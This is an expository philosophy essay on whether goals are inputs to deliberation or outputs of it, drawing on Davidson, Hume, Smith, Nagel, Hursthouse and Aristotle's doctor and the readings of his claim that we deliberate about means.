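# Whether goals are inputs to deliberation or outputs of it

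## The question and the terms it uses

Deliberation is reasoning about what to do that can end in an intention or an action. Some philosophers think people bring their goals to deliberation and work out how to reach them. Others think people also form their goals by deliberating.

An ordinary Saturday can illustrate both. Nora has asked two friends to her flat for the evening, and she wakes with a headache. She asks herself how to get rid of the headache and how to have a good evening, not whether to do either. By ten o'clock she has taken a painkiller and decided to cook a fish stew, and she sets off for the market.

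A goal, or end, is something an agent acts or plans for the sake of. From the start, Nora's goals include relief from her headache and a good evening, and by ten o'clock they also include the stew. A final goal is one that the agent pursues at least partly for its own sake, as Nora presumably pursues the evening with her friends. The word "partly" matters because an agent can also pursue a final goal for the sake of something else. In *Choosing Ends*, the philosopher Schmidtz (2008) gives the example of a two-mile run, which somebody might want both to be out running and to be healthy.

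Nora's painkiller is an instrumental means because it causes the relief. The stew is a constituent means because eating it together is part of the good evening. In Schmidtz's example, the same run can be either kind of means. It is an instrumental means to health, but if the runner's goal is to get some exercise, it is a constituent means because the run is the exercise.

Philosophers of action often use "desire" broadly, for any attitude of being in favour of something, from a craving to a sense of duty. Donald Davidson called this a "pro attitude". Some writers use the word more narrowly, including Fehige (2001), who ties desire to feeling in *Instrumentalism*. Roughly, a person desires something in his sense if thinking of it fully and vividly would please her, or thinking of its absence would pain her. Someone who keeps a tedious promise from duty desires to keep it in the broad sense,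 but perhaps not in Fehige's.

An intention is a commitment to act that settles what to do and is not readily reconsidered. Nora may think again if the fish stall is shut, but she does not do so at every street corner. Intentions also differ from beliefs in how facts bear on them. *Practical Reason*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024), gives the example of a person who intends to go shopping on Wednesday. She does not drop the intention when she notices that she has not yet gone, but if she believed that she had gone, she should give up that belief at once.

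### Three questions

The question of whether goals come before deliberation or result from it can mean at least three things, and answering it in one sense does not settle the others.

The question of which goals are already in place when reasoning starts is about a particular episode of someone's thinking. On the common view, as Wallace and Kiesewetter describe it, reasoning takes some of a person's attitudes as input and forms or modifies others as output. On Saturday morning, Nora's goal of having a good evening is an input, and her intention to make the stew is an output. But she may have spent the previous week wondering whether to invite anyone, so a goal that is in place at the start of one episode can be the output of an earlier one.

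A goal also doesn't have to be a premise to be in place. Alvarez (2010) argues in *Reasons for Action and Practical Reasoning* that people who are working out what to do seldom use their own wants as premises. The goal gives the reasoning its purpose, and the premises show what is good about the action. Nora thinks about fish, her friends and the time. On this view, the goal of a good evening is an input only in a weak sense, because it makes these thoughts a search for a dinner, but she never reasons from the statement that she wants one.

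Whether reasoning can support or criticise a final goal is a question about justification. The best-known negative answer is instrumentalism, the view that all practical reasoning finds means to goals that reasoning did not supply. Fehige says that the choice of means can be more or less rational, but ends cannot. Schmidtz points out that instrumentalism goes well beyond the idea that rational people seek effective means to their ends, because it also holds that rational choice involves nothing else.

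One motive for the addition is that criticising somebody's ends seems to require values that hold whatever she happens to want, and many philosophers doubt that a scientific account of nature leaves room for such values. Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that "Take the necessary means to your ends" is itself a norm, and if it binds at all, it binds people whether or not they care to comply. Anyone who rules out objective norms therefore has to explain why this one is an exception. An instrumentalist can still allow some criticism of ends without appealing to independent values, by setting one of a person's goals against the rest, as when a taste for leisure gets in the way of a career that matters more to her. Opponents want to allow more than this. *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, a dissertation, proposes three further ways to revise one's ends: finding out what the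 objects of one's desires really are, which can show them to be incompatible; attending to what gives pleasure; and adjusting one's ends in the light of love or friendship.

A person can give up a goal while deliberating without anyone having criticised it. Wallace and Kiesewetter set out a widely discussed reading of the instrumental norm, on which it requires only that means and ends cohere. A person can meet it either by taking the means or by giving up the end. If Nora's headache turns out to be flu, she may cancel her evening with friends because going through with it would be too hard, without concluding that such evenings are a bad thing to want.

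A goal can explain an action even when no deliberation took place. In *The Conclusion of Practical Reasoning*, Brunero uses the case of the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who gets off the bus because it is his stop but does so from habit, without reasoning about it, to distinguish acting for a reason from acting on reasoning. A goal can also figure in deliberation without explaining what the person does. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe somebody who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should go back to work on a conference paper.

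### How general a goal is

Suppose a neighbour sees Nora at the fish stall and asks what she is doing there. She could say that she wants to be happy, that she is making a stew for friends tonight, or that she aims to buy this piece of monkfish from this man at 10.14 with this banknote.

The answer about happiness would still have been true if she had bought lamb or gone back to bed, so it does not explain why she is at the fish stall. The answer about the monkfish fits only one act and repeats what the neighbour can already see. The answer about the stew is more informative than either. From it, the neighbour can expect that she will look for onions next and try another stall if this one sells out, and he would have to withdraw it if she fed the fish to her cat. Whether a goal explains an action therefore depends on how general the goal is, and two people who disagree about this may be thinking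 of goals at different levels of generality.

Decision theory has its own version of the answer about happiness. It represents a person's preferences by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes she prefers. An action counts as rational if it has the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. Some theorists ascribe preferences to people solely on the basis of what they do. In that case, as Wallace and Kiesewetter observe, virtually anything a person does could pass as an attempt to maximise expected utility. Their main concern is with rationality as a standard, since a requirement that nobody could break is not a requirement. The theory still has some content because it constrains the whole pattern of a person's preferences. For example, it requires transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C must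 prefer A to C), which people can violate. But a goal that fits every possible action also fails to explain why a person took one action rather than another.

Generality also matters within deliberation. People want to succeed in their careers and be loyal to their friends without being clear what either would require of them. Wallace and Kiesewetter remark that such aims are poor starting points for a search for means until someone makes them more definite, a step philosophers call specification. Reasoning usually stops at some level of detail. A driver who finds ten equally good parking spaces just takes one, and Brunero thinks it implausible that her reasoning extends to the choice of space or the position of her hands on the wheel. But some details do matter. In an example he borrows from Anton Ford, someone has reasoned as far as cutting a wire to disarm a bomb, but does not know whether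 this wire will disarm it or set it off.

### Four answers

One common answer is that goals are inputs, so a person starts from what she already wants and reasons about how to get it. The belief-desire model, which explains an action by a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, fits this answer well. So does the position that Wallace and Kiesewetter call internalism, on which a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve one of her existing motivations.

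Others hold that goals are outputs. Henry Richardson argued in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), that people can rationally establish, specify and reconcile their ends, including those they value solely for their own sake.

One could also say that a goal is the output of one round of deliberation and an input to the next. Drawing on Michael Bratman's theory of plans, Brunero describes someone who decides on Monday where to eat on Friday. For the rest of the week, that person treats the choice of restaurant as settled and still has to work out how best to drive there.

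The last answer is that goals take shape only in acting. Tenenbaum, in *Precis of rational powers in action*, holds that people act over long periods for ends that leave partly open what would count as achieving them, such as writing a book. *After Orthogonality*, an essay in The Gradient about people and AI systems, argues for a related but more radical view, that rational people do not have goals and instead fit their actions to practices, such as mathematics or friendship, that have their own standards of doing well.

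Nora's Saturday gives each side some support. She had the evening in mind before she began to think. She settled on the stew by thinking, and that choice then guided her shopping. What makes the evening good may be a conversation that none of the three could have described beforehand.

### What deliberation ends in

Calling a goal an output of deliberation assumes something about what deliberation can produce, which philosophers also dispute. They disagree about where a line of reasoning concludes, as opposed to where it is merely interrupted, for instance by a phone call.

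There are three standard views about what practical reasoning ends in. Joseph Raz and Robert Audi hold that it ends in a belief about what one ought, or has reason, to do. John Broome and Sarah Paul hold that it ends in an intention. Dancy, Christine Korsgaard and Sergio Tenenbaum, among others, hold that it ends in the action itself, a view that Elizabeth Anscombe and others attribute to Aristotle.

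The usual objection to the last of these views is a case in which the action does not occur. Someone intends to turn on the light because it is getting too dark to read. She forms the intention to flip the switch, but a sudden paralysis prevents her from moving her arm. Brunero finds nothing incomplete or defective in her reasoning. He makes the same point with a man who decides to buy a coffee but meets a friend with urgent news on the way and never gets to the shop. In both cases, the reasoning seems to have finished when the person formed the intention.

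Raz replies that the argument proves too much. A weak-willed person may reason impeccably to the judgement that he ought to act and then fail to form the intention. It would be odd to ask him when he will finish reasoning, because he has finished and lacks resolve. By the same argument, reasoning stops at the belief. Brunero accepts this description of the weak-willed man but denies that all practical reasoning passes through a belief about what one ought to do. He imagines thinking that he ought not to go out tonight, but intending to go to a party anyway and believing that the only way there is up 27th Street. From that intention and belief he forms an intention to drive up 27th Street, without ever believing that he ought to. If he had been distracted just before that last step, his reasoning would have been unfinished. Brunero concludes that practical reasoning can end in an intention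 or in a belief. His reply to Raz looks sound as far as it goes, since people do work out means to things they think they should not be doing.

Dancy, who defends the action view, replies that the central cases of practical reasoning end in action, and that interrupted cases count as reasoning because they resemble the central ones closely enough. Brunero answers that the supposedly central cases already contain two things, some reasoning and an action based on it. He compares Dancy to a man who counts the television show after a football game as part of the game, and who treats games without the show as imperfect games. A milder version of the action view says that the conclusion is an action because the concluding intention is about an action. Tenenbaum objects that this changes the thesis into one about what the conclusion represents.

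The boundaries between the three views are somewhat blurred. Marušić and Schwenkler argue that an intention just is a belief about what one will do, held on the basis of practical reasoning. Wallace and Kiesewetter add that even those who think reasoning can end in action mean intentional action, which includes an attitude. They also say that all parties should accept that people have some capacity to change their intentions in response to reasons. The parties disagree about whether exercising that capacity is reasoning.

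These views differ on what it means for a goal to be an output. If reasoning ends in belief, it can lead to the belief that some goal is worth having, but adopting the goal is a further step. If it ends in intention, it can produce the goal itself, because once Nora intends to make the stew, she buys fish in order to make it. If it ends in action, a person may not have a fully formed goal until she is already working on it.

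## Turning on a light: desires as the starting point of action

People who treat goals as inputs to deliberation usually rely on the belief-desire model. Most discussions of that model begin with Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001). In its main example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson thinks these are four descriptions of a single action.

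The man flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light. According to Davidson, this kind of explanation works by indicating a "primary reason", which consists of a pro attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that the action is of that kind. The man wants to turn on the light, and he believes that flipping the switch will do so. People rarely mention both the attitude and the belief, because either one usually makes the other obvious. A sailor who says she is easing the jib because that will stop the mainsail from backing does not need to add that she wants to stop it.

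A primary reason explains an action only under some of its descriptions. The man's desire for light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, although both were the same event, because he did not believe that alerting a prowler would turn on a light. Davidson adds that the desire does not explain why he illuminated the room either. Presumably this is because people turn on lights to illuminate rooms and not the other way round, so a different desire, such as wanting to find a book, must explain why he illuminated the room. Davidson therefore requires the belief that is part of a primary reason to be about the action under a particular description.

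The desire is also for a kind of action rather than a particular act. The man turned on the light at a particular moment, with a particular movement of his finger, but his desire specified neither, and any of an indefinitely large number of acts would have satisfied it. Davidson thinks the similar wording of "I turned on the light" and "I wanted to turn on the light" can hide this. The first sentence reports a particular event, while the second can be true even if no light comes on. Nora's over-precise answer at the fish stall is wrong for the same reason, since she had no desire for that purchase in all its detail. So even if a desire comes first, the agent still has something to settle, such as whether to use the switch by the door or the lamp by the chair.

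Davidson's other main claim is that the primary reason causes the action. He argues that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. For example, a driver near a junction may want to signal but raise his arm only to wave to a friend. He does not raise his arm *because* he wants to signal, and Davidson takes this "because" to be causal.

However, a desire and a belief can cause what a person does without being the person's reason for doing it. Alston (1986), in *An Action-Plan Interpretation of Purposive Explanations of Actions*, repeats a well-known case of a man who wants to inherit a fortune and believes he will get it if he kills his uncle. The thought agitates him so much that he drives badly and kills his uncle by accident. His desire and belief caused the death, but he did not kill his uncle in order to inherit. In 1963 Davidson hoped for sufficient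 conditions for intentional action, but he later concluded that nobody could state them without using the notion of intention.

### Hume's chain of answers

The model goes back to David Hume, who wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". On his account, reason can discover that one thing leads to another, but this discovery moves people to act only if they care about at least one of the two.

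In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, and he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason, since he does not avoid pain for the sake of anything else. He might also have said that he needs his health for his work, his work for money and money for pleasure, but he could give no further reason for wanting pleasure. Hume thinks the reasons must end somewhere, because people cannot want everything only as a way of getting something else. Elizabeth Anscombe later used a similar series of "Why?" questions to study intention.

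This is a good argument that people have some final goals, though it does not show that those goals are always pleasure and the avoidance of pain. The man could have stopped at the first question by saying that he likes exercise, as Schmidtz's runner might. The argument also does not show how he acquired his final goals. Hume's questions put goals in order of justification, which need not be the order in which he acquired them. Someone whose last answer is "because I love playing the cello" may have taken up the cello at forty after weighing it against several other ways of spending his evenings.

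### Smith's argument from direction of fit

The most influential modern argument for Hume's position is due to Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*. It concerns motivating reasons, the reasons that explain what somebody does, as opposed to normative reasons, which count in favour of doing it. The argument has three steps:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
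2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire something.

It follows that anyone with a motivating reason has a desire. Smith thinks a belief cannot take the desire's place, because beliefs have to fit the world.

"Fit" is a metaphor for the difference between intentions and beliefs that the Wednesday shopping trip illustrated. Smith finds the same difference between desires and beliefs. If the man in Davidson's example believes that the light is on and then sees that the room is dark, his belief tends to disappear. If he desires that the light be on, he tends to keep that desire when he sees the dark room, and it disposes him to turn the light on.

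The first step is plausible because explanations by motivating reasons mention purposes. The other two are more open to dispute. Hopes and wishes also persist when a person discovers that the facts are otherwise, and it is odd to call all of them desires. Smith responds by restating his conclusion in terms of Davidson's broader notion of a pro attitude. Lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare warn that if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then of course there is a desire whenever she acts. The conclusion would then be hard to dispute but uninformative, much like a utility function constructed to fit whatever a person does.

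The word "must" in the second step is also a problem. It naturally reads as setting a standard, so that someone whose goal is a lit room has failed at something if the room stays dark. But Smith explains desire only by what it tends to bring about, and a person could tend to bring something about without regarding its absence as any kind of failure.

Even if all three steps are right, they don't show where the desire came from. Someone could agree that the man desires light whenever he acts for the sake of light, and add that he formed this desire by concluding that he ought to check the fuse box. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a short reply published in *Mind* later the same year, objects that Smith had not identified the central issue between Hume's followers and their opponents, let alone settled it.

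In *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, Sinhababu (2008) defends a version of Hume's theory that adds a separate claim about where desires come from. The first thesis is that action requires a desire and a belief about means, and no other mental state. The second, which Sinhababu calls "Desire Out? Desire In!", is that reasoning can change a desire as its conclusion only if there was a desire among its premises. As Sinhababu points out, this second thesis is stronger than what Smith defends. It also bears most directly on whether goals are inputs to deliberation.

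### Desires reached by reasoning

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel distinguished desires that simply come over people, such as hunger, from motivated desires, which people arrive at by decision and after deliberation. For example, a hungry person who finds nothing appetising in the refrigerator wants to go shopping for groceries. She has a reason for wanting to go to the shop, but not for being hungry, which is just caused by lack of food.

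Nagel accepts that there is a desire behind every intentional action if motivated desires count. He thinks this is true only because anyone who pursues a goal thereby qualifies as wanting it. Whatever explains a motivated desire also explains the action, and he sees no guarantee that this explanation will include another desire. Suppose Nora notices on Saturday night that she has an early train on Monday. She feels nothing in particular about Monday, but she sets an alarm. On Nagel's account, recognizing that she will have a reason to be up early on Monday can be enough to move her now. She then wants to set the alarm, but mentioning this desire adds nothing to the explanation.

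The shopping case is no problem for the belief-desire model, because the desire for groceries comes from hunger. Davidson even doubts that desire needs a separate step to pass from an end to the means. In his example, someone who wants a beautiful lawn and pulls up weeds to get one simply sees something desirable in pulling them up. Nora's alarm is harder for the model to explain. A follower of Hume would say that she had a standing desire for her life to go reasonably well all along, even though she did not feel it. An example from Fehige gives this reply some support. A plumber is concentrating on a dripping tap in order to earn his children's college fees. He is not thinking about his children, but they are still dear to him, because the thought of their happiness would please him if he had it. By the same test, Nora has the standing desire if vividly imagining a missed train and a ruined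 Monday would pain her.

A desire can also help cause an action even when the same thing explains both. A match explains both why a fuse burned and why the charge went off, but the charge would not have gone off without the fuse. Nagel therefore has not shown that motivated desires have no effect on action, only that the need for a desire at the moment of action does not establish the need for an earlier one.

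The real disagreement is over whether there is always a desire further back, and moral beliefs are the usual test case. People say they did something because they believed it was right. As May (2013) describes the dispute in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, Hume's followers insist on connecting this belief with a motive the person already had, perhaps a desire to do what is right, while rationalists allow the belief a more independent role. May argues that the Humean theory excludes some explanations people ordinarily accept, so its defenders need to argue for the extra motive. That seems fair, though Fehige's test would sometimes supply such an argument, since some people do feel pleasure at the thought of having done right. But if the only evidence for the prior desire is that the person acted, the theory's defenders are assuming what they set out to show.

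### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn (1993) imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on a radio whenever he saw that it was off. He would not be doing it to hear music, the news or anything else. Quinn thought this state might help explain what caused him to turn on a particular radio, but that it would not make the act sensible.

Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, call this man radioman and add that his other attitudes affect what he does, so he does not act by reflex. If he believes there are radios in a room, he will go in, but he will stay out if he also believes someone has wired them to explosives. Radioman therefore seems to meet Smith's description of someone with a desire. When he sees that a radio is off, his state persists and he sets about turning it on.

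Smithies and Weiss defend Quinn's claim that radioman has no reason to turn on radios. They are concerned with what is rational for a person given the information he has, and they hold that he has a reason of this kind only if he could rationally come to believe, on reflection, that he has it. Radioman can reflect that he does not feel like listening to anything, does not enjoy pressing the buttons and does nobody any good by it. He could not even discover his disposition by reflection, because he would have to infer it from his behavior. Smithies and Weiss conclude that he has no desire to turn on radios either, since a desire would give him at least some reason to do so. He lacks any tendency to feel attracted to turning them on.

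The Humean can keep the broad notion of desire and deny that every desire gives a reason. In *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, Pineda-Oliva takes a desire to be basically a disposition to bring about its content, and defends this view against the radio case. The Humean's reply fits the distinction between motivating and normative reasons, because Smith's argument is about what explains an action, and a desire can explain an action without making it sensible. Davidson allows that someone may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing, even when he gives in to it.

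But Davidson also requires an explanation by reasons to identify something the agent saw in the action. The paint drinker at least feels the appeal of drinking paint, whereas radioman sees nothing appealing in turning on radios. Radioman appears to satisfy Smith's account of desire but fail Davidson's condition on explanation, so the belief-desire model is less unified than it looks.

Alternatively, the Humean can adopt a narrower notion of desire, such as Fehige's, on which radioman desires that a radio come on only if the thought of it pleases him. It doesn't please him, so he has no desire, and it is no longer puzzling that he has no reason. But if he still acts intentionally, the Humean must accept that he does so without a desire. Smithies and Weiss would not find this surprising, since they think a creature with no feelings could have states that motivate it just as ours motivate us.

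Either way, radioman's reasoning starts from something it did not produce. He can ask where the nearest radio is and whether the door is locked, just as Nora can ask where to buy fish. If Quinn is right, an attitude can lead a person to look for means without giving him anything he regards as worth achieving. Nora also looks for means, but she does so for an evening with friends, which she regards as worth having.

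### The torn photograph

Rosalind Hursthouse's "Arational Actions" (1991) describes Jane, who in a fit of hatred for Joan tears at a photograph of Joan and gouges out its eyes. Hursthouse calls an action arational if the agent does it intentionally but not for a reason, and would not have done it without being in the grip of an emotion. Kicking a door in anger and jumping for joy are more everyday examples.

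She objects to the belief component of Davidson's primary reason. Jane may well want to hurt Joan, but she does not believe that tearing a photograph hurts the person in it. If the model requires this belief, it wrongly describes an angry woman as superstitious. Nor is Jane trying to calm herself down or send Joan a message. She does not seem to believe that tearing the photograph belongs to any desirable kind of action.

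Smith replied in 1998 that a more modest desire and belief explain what Jane does. She wants to gouge out the eyes in the photograph, and she believes that moving her nails across the paper in this way will do it. Her anger explains why she has that desire. The two explanations are compatible because one explains why her hands move as they do and the other why she wants to attack a photograph. Davidson had already allowed for this in 1963, when he said that people who answer "Why did you do it?" with "For no reason" can mean that they had no reason beyond wanting to do it.

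In *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, Scarantino and Nielsen reject this reply. They argue that a belief and a desire are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause emotional actions. In their view, some of the actions Hursthouse describes really are means to an end, while others resemble what animals do when something blocks their motivations or two motivations conflict.

Smith's reply is convincing up to a point in Jane's case. She goes for the eyes and not the corner of the picture, and if it were lying face down she would probably turn it over, so something like an aim is guiding her hands. It is less clear that a man who lashes out at the nearest door wants to kick that door, as opposed to just kicking it. Jane's desire also does little to explain why she tears at the picture, because citing it comes close to repeating what she is doing. Her anger explains most of it. And there is no sign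 that she started from a desire to damage photographs and looked for a way to satisfy it. The desire may have arisen only when her hand first moved.

### When the desire begins

If desires cause actions, they presumably exist before the actions begin. Alston thinks that most defenders of the causal view assume this, though they seldom say so, and he disputes it. He says that when someone opens a refrigerator to get a beer, getting the beer is her purpose because of the plan guiding her at the time. The plan represents the open door as a means to the beer, and she corrects her movements whenever they depart from the plan. If the handle sticks, she tries another way. If the door swings open by itself, she skips pulling it and reaches for the beer, which shows that she was pulling in order to get the beer.

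Alston then imagines someone in whom complete plans of this kind arise without any earlier want. He argues that as long as such a plan is guiding her movements, she is opening the refrigerator to get a beer. A defender of Davidson could answer that being guided by the plan is a way of wanting the beer, which seems right if "pro attitude" is as broad as Davidson makes it. But this answer makes the desire part of the action and gives up any claim that it came earlier.

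In most cases, which are less exotic, the desire does come before the action, but it can still come after the deliberation. Nora's desire to buy fish, for example, came from settling on the stew. Together with her belief that the market sells fish, it caused her to set off. It meets every condition that Davidson and Smith lay down, yet she did not have it an hour earlier. Davidson's definition is also not meant to describe how the agent reasoned. He says that one can always construct premises from an agent's attitude and belief that show something desirable about the action, but he offers this as an analysis of acting for a reason.

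Nora's wish for fish served an earlier goal, so a follower of Hume can trace it back to her wish for a good evening. To show that all goals are inputs, he has to trace every desire that people reach by thinking back to an earlier one. It does not help him that people always have a desire when they act, and their desires can still be open to criticism. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith combined his theory of motivation with the view that even desires for things for their own sake are open to rational criticism. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), he thinks the book was wrong about what makes such desires open to criticism, and looks for a better answer in what it is to be an agent.

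## The doctor who does not ask whether to heal: Aristotle on deliberation

About two thousand years before Hume, Aristotle made a claim that sounds much like Hume's in Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*: "We deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, he says, nor an orator about whether to persuade. They assume the end and consider how to reach it.

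Aristotle makes this remark about the doctor while working out what people can deliberate about. Nobody deliberates about the solstices or the rain, and no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians, because they can do nothing about these things. People deliberate about what they can bring about by their own efforts when the outcome is uncertain, as in medicine and navigation. They deliberate more about navigation than about gymnastics because navigation has fewer exact rules.

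### Working back from health

The procedure Aristotle describes starts from the end and works backwards:

1. Assume the end.
2. Ask what would bring it about. If several things would, choose the one that would do so most easily and best.
3. Ask what would bring that about, and continue until you reach something you can do yourself.
4. If you reach something impossible, such as needing money you cannot get, give up the search.
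5. Otherwise, do the thing you reached last.

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle describes a doctor who wants to make a patient healthy. For that, the patient's body must be in a balanced state, and for that it must be warm. Rubbing would warm it, and the doctor can rub the patient now. He stops deliberating and starts rubbing, so the last step he thought of is the first one he takes. If all goes well, the rubbing produces warmth, the warmth produces balance, and the patient recovers.

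Aristotle compares deliberation to how geometers analyse a figure they want to construct. A simple example, though not his, is drawing an equilateral triangle on a given line. The geometer imagines the finished triangle and asks where its third corner would be. It would be as far from each end of the line as the ends are from each other, so it would lie where two circles cross, each centred on one end and passing through the other. She can draw these circles with a compass, so she begins with them.

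The philosopher Callard uses this comparison to contrast Aristotle with contemporary accounts, in which a deliberator checks whether a proposed action is permissible or whether there is a better one. Aristotle's deliberator derives an action from a fixed end, much as a geometer follows rules to construct a square inside a circle rather than drawing one by eye. This fits the doctor's reasoning from health to rubbing, but the second step leaves some room for comparison, since a doctor who could also use a hot bath has to ask which would work better.

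The doctor also takes some things for granted at the other end of the chain. Aristotle says that people do not deliberate about particular facts, such as whether this is bread or is properly baked, because they perceive them. The doctor feels that the patient's skin is cold. If he had to deliberate about that too, he would never finish.

### What counts as a means

If Aristotle means that reason only finds ways to reach ends that desire has chosen, his view is close to Hume's. Terence Irwin and others think this reading cannot be right, because Aristotle gives the intellect a much larger part in living well. They point out that the Greek phrase usually translated as "means" is *ta pros to telos*, literally "the things towards the end", which could include constituents of the end as well as its causes.

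*Deliberation and Practical Reason* (Wiggins 1980) distinguishes instrumental means, such as a cloak for somebody who is cold, from means that are constituents of the end. If people can deliberate about constituents too, they can deliberate about what health or living well consists in. John Cooper and Irwin read Aristotle similarly. As Irwin puts it, practical intelligence that is concerned with constituents is also concerned with ends.

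The *Metaphysics* gives this reading some support. Aristotle says there that the warmth in the patient's body is either part of health or leads to something that is part of it, so the doctor can reason about constituents of health before arriving at the rubbing. In Book VI of the *Ethics*, he also says that people with practical wisdom, the virtue of thinking well about how to act, deliberate well about what contributes to the good life in general, not just to health or strength. It is hard to see how anyone could do this without forming a view of what a good life contains.

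Wiggins also appeals to Aristotle's remark that choice reveals character better than action does. If people chose only causal means, their choices would seem to reveal their skill more than their character. Wiggins thinks the self-indulgent man's choices show his character because they reveal his mistaken conception of the end.

This remark can also be explained another way. In *Ethics with Aristotle*, Broadie (1991) stresses that for Aristotle a choice is always of one thing for the sake of another. Suppose two doctors choose the same expensive treatment, one to cure the patient and the other to increase the bill. Their choices differ because the end is part of each choice. We can learn about the doctors' characters from these choices even if neither ever deliberated about the end.

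### The case for taking Aristotle literally

Thomas Tuozzo defended the literal reading in "Aristotelian Deliberation is Not of Ends" (1991). Cammack also defends it in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends* (2013), and argues that this reading doesn't make ends irrational. On her account, Aristotle thinks of deliberation as only one kind of reasoning, concerned with practical matters in the deliberator's power, and people can reason about their ends in other ways.

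Cammack's first objection to the constituent reading is that it erases the distinction Aristotle is drawing. If deciding what counts as health is deliberating about things "towards" health, it is unclear what deliberating about health itself would be. Aristotle repeats the distinction several times, so he presumably thought it mattered.

Cammack also notes that when Aristotle investigates happiness, he speaks of considering, examining, searching for and defining it, but never of deliberating about it. Martha Nussbaum, who shares the constituent reading, cites one passage from the *Metaphysics* and two from the *Politics* that Wiggins also cites. Cammack replies that none of them contains the verb for deliberating. This makes them weaker evidence about deliberation, though they still show that Aristotle recognised constituents of ends.

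Both sides cite the end of Aristotle's discussion of good deliberation in Book VI. He has just said that a clever bad man may successfully work out how to get what he wants and end up with "a great evil". Excellent deliberation therefore needs a good end as well as an effective way to reach it. In Ross's translation, Aristotle concludes that excellent deliberation is correctness about "what conduces to the end of which practical wisdom is the true apprehension". In both the Greek and the English, "of which" can refer either to the end or to what conduces to it.

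Wiggins reads the sentence as saying that practical wisdom grasps the end, and infers that finding and specifying the end is an intellectual problem. Cammack counts the same lines among the places where Aristotle repeats his denial that we deliberate about ends. She thinks another part of reason, *nous*, grasps ends and vice clouds it. Even if Wiggins is right about the grammar, the sentence would show only that practical wisdom includes a true view of the end, which a person could have reached without deliberating.

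Upbringing is one way people come to grasp their ends. *Nature of deliberation in Aristotle*, a thesis from the University of Edinburgh, argues that people grasp moral ends through a character they acquire by habituation, and deliberate only about means. Broadie describes how habituation might begin. A child learns that others expect her to do certain things even when they know she doesn't feel like it, and so discovers that some things are worth doing although they are not immediately pleasant. De Sousa (2024), in *Practical Reason and its role in determining the ends of action*, argues that only fully virtuous people can aim at fine ends for their own sakes, but that people with less than full virtue, including the weak-willed, can still aim at those ends.

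On any of these accounts, Aristotle differs from an instrumentalist. He thinks a good person wishes for what is truly good, while a bad person may wish for anything. Goals can therefore be mistaken even if nobody reaches them by deliberating.

### What a doctor can decide

The reading that people deliberate only about means is probably closer to Aristotle's words. But some of the dispute is about what counts as deliberation. If any reasoning about what to do counts, then a doctor who works out what health would be for a particular patient, in order to treat him, is deliberating about an end.

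Cammack also disagrees on substance, since she holds that individuals do not settle what their ends are or what those ends contain. In her view, nature makes living well the end of human beings, and friendship is part of living well whether or not anybody decides that it is. Healing is the end of medicine, so someone who takes up medicine does not separately choose healing. She quotes the political theorist Susan Bickford, who asks whether a doctor's purpose is to prolong life at any cost, to spare pain, or to let the patient decide. Cammack answers that these are competing means to treating well when a doctor is treating a particular patient, and that a whole community has to decide what doctors in general are for, through its laws and customs.

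Her answer works less well for an individual patient. Suppose a dying man can have an operation that would give him three more months, mostly in hospital, or go home with good pain relief and live for a few weeks. In choosing between them, he and his doctor partly decide what treating him well would be. They could not have described that result beforehand and then picked the better route to it. Wiggins's reading describes this choice better, whatever Aristotle would have called it.

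Cammack is more convincing about communities. A single doctor cannot decide that giving tax advice is medicine, and the law may determine whether she can help a patient to die. Such limits are inputs to her deliberation, though they may be outputs of deliberation by a parliament or a professional body.

The constituent reading also has trouble when constituents conflict. If honesty and kindness are both parts of living well, and neither serves anything higher, a doctor who cannot be both has no common end for deciding between them. Wiggins accepts this and relies on a sensitive appreciation of the situation. A reading that goes back to Thomas Aquinas instead gives living well a single highest form. In Book X, Aristotle says that perfect happiness is contemplation, and that a life of the other virtues is happy only in a secondary way. This supplies a common end, but it is not obvious how the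 value of contemplation would help the doctor choose between honesty and kindness.

### Whether some goal must always be given

In Book I, Aristotle makes a different argument about ends. He says that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would go on forever and desire would be "empty and futile". Hume's questions about exercise rest on a similar thought, but Aristotle also mentions a single end for whose sake people want everything else, and concludes that this end is the best good.

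Many readers accuse Aristotle of a fallacy here. Green, in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, describes the alleged mistake as a move from the claim that each thing people do aims at some good to the claim that everything they do aims at a single good. The inference is invalid, just as the fact that everyone has a mother does not imply that one woman is everyone's mother. Critics disagree about whether he makes the mistake in the first sentence of Book I or in the later sentence about empty desire.

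Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, argues that the later sentence does not contain this fallacy. He calls an end universal if people pursue every end for its sake, and non-instrumental if they do not pursue it for the sake of any other end. Suppose there is at least one end of each kind, and call a universal end *a*. People pursue every end other than *a* for the sake of *a*, so none of those ends is non-instrumental. Since at least one end is non-instrumental, it must be *a*. There cannot be a second universal end, because people would then pursue *a* for its sake, which would make *a* instrumental. So the two assumptions imply that there is a single highest end.

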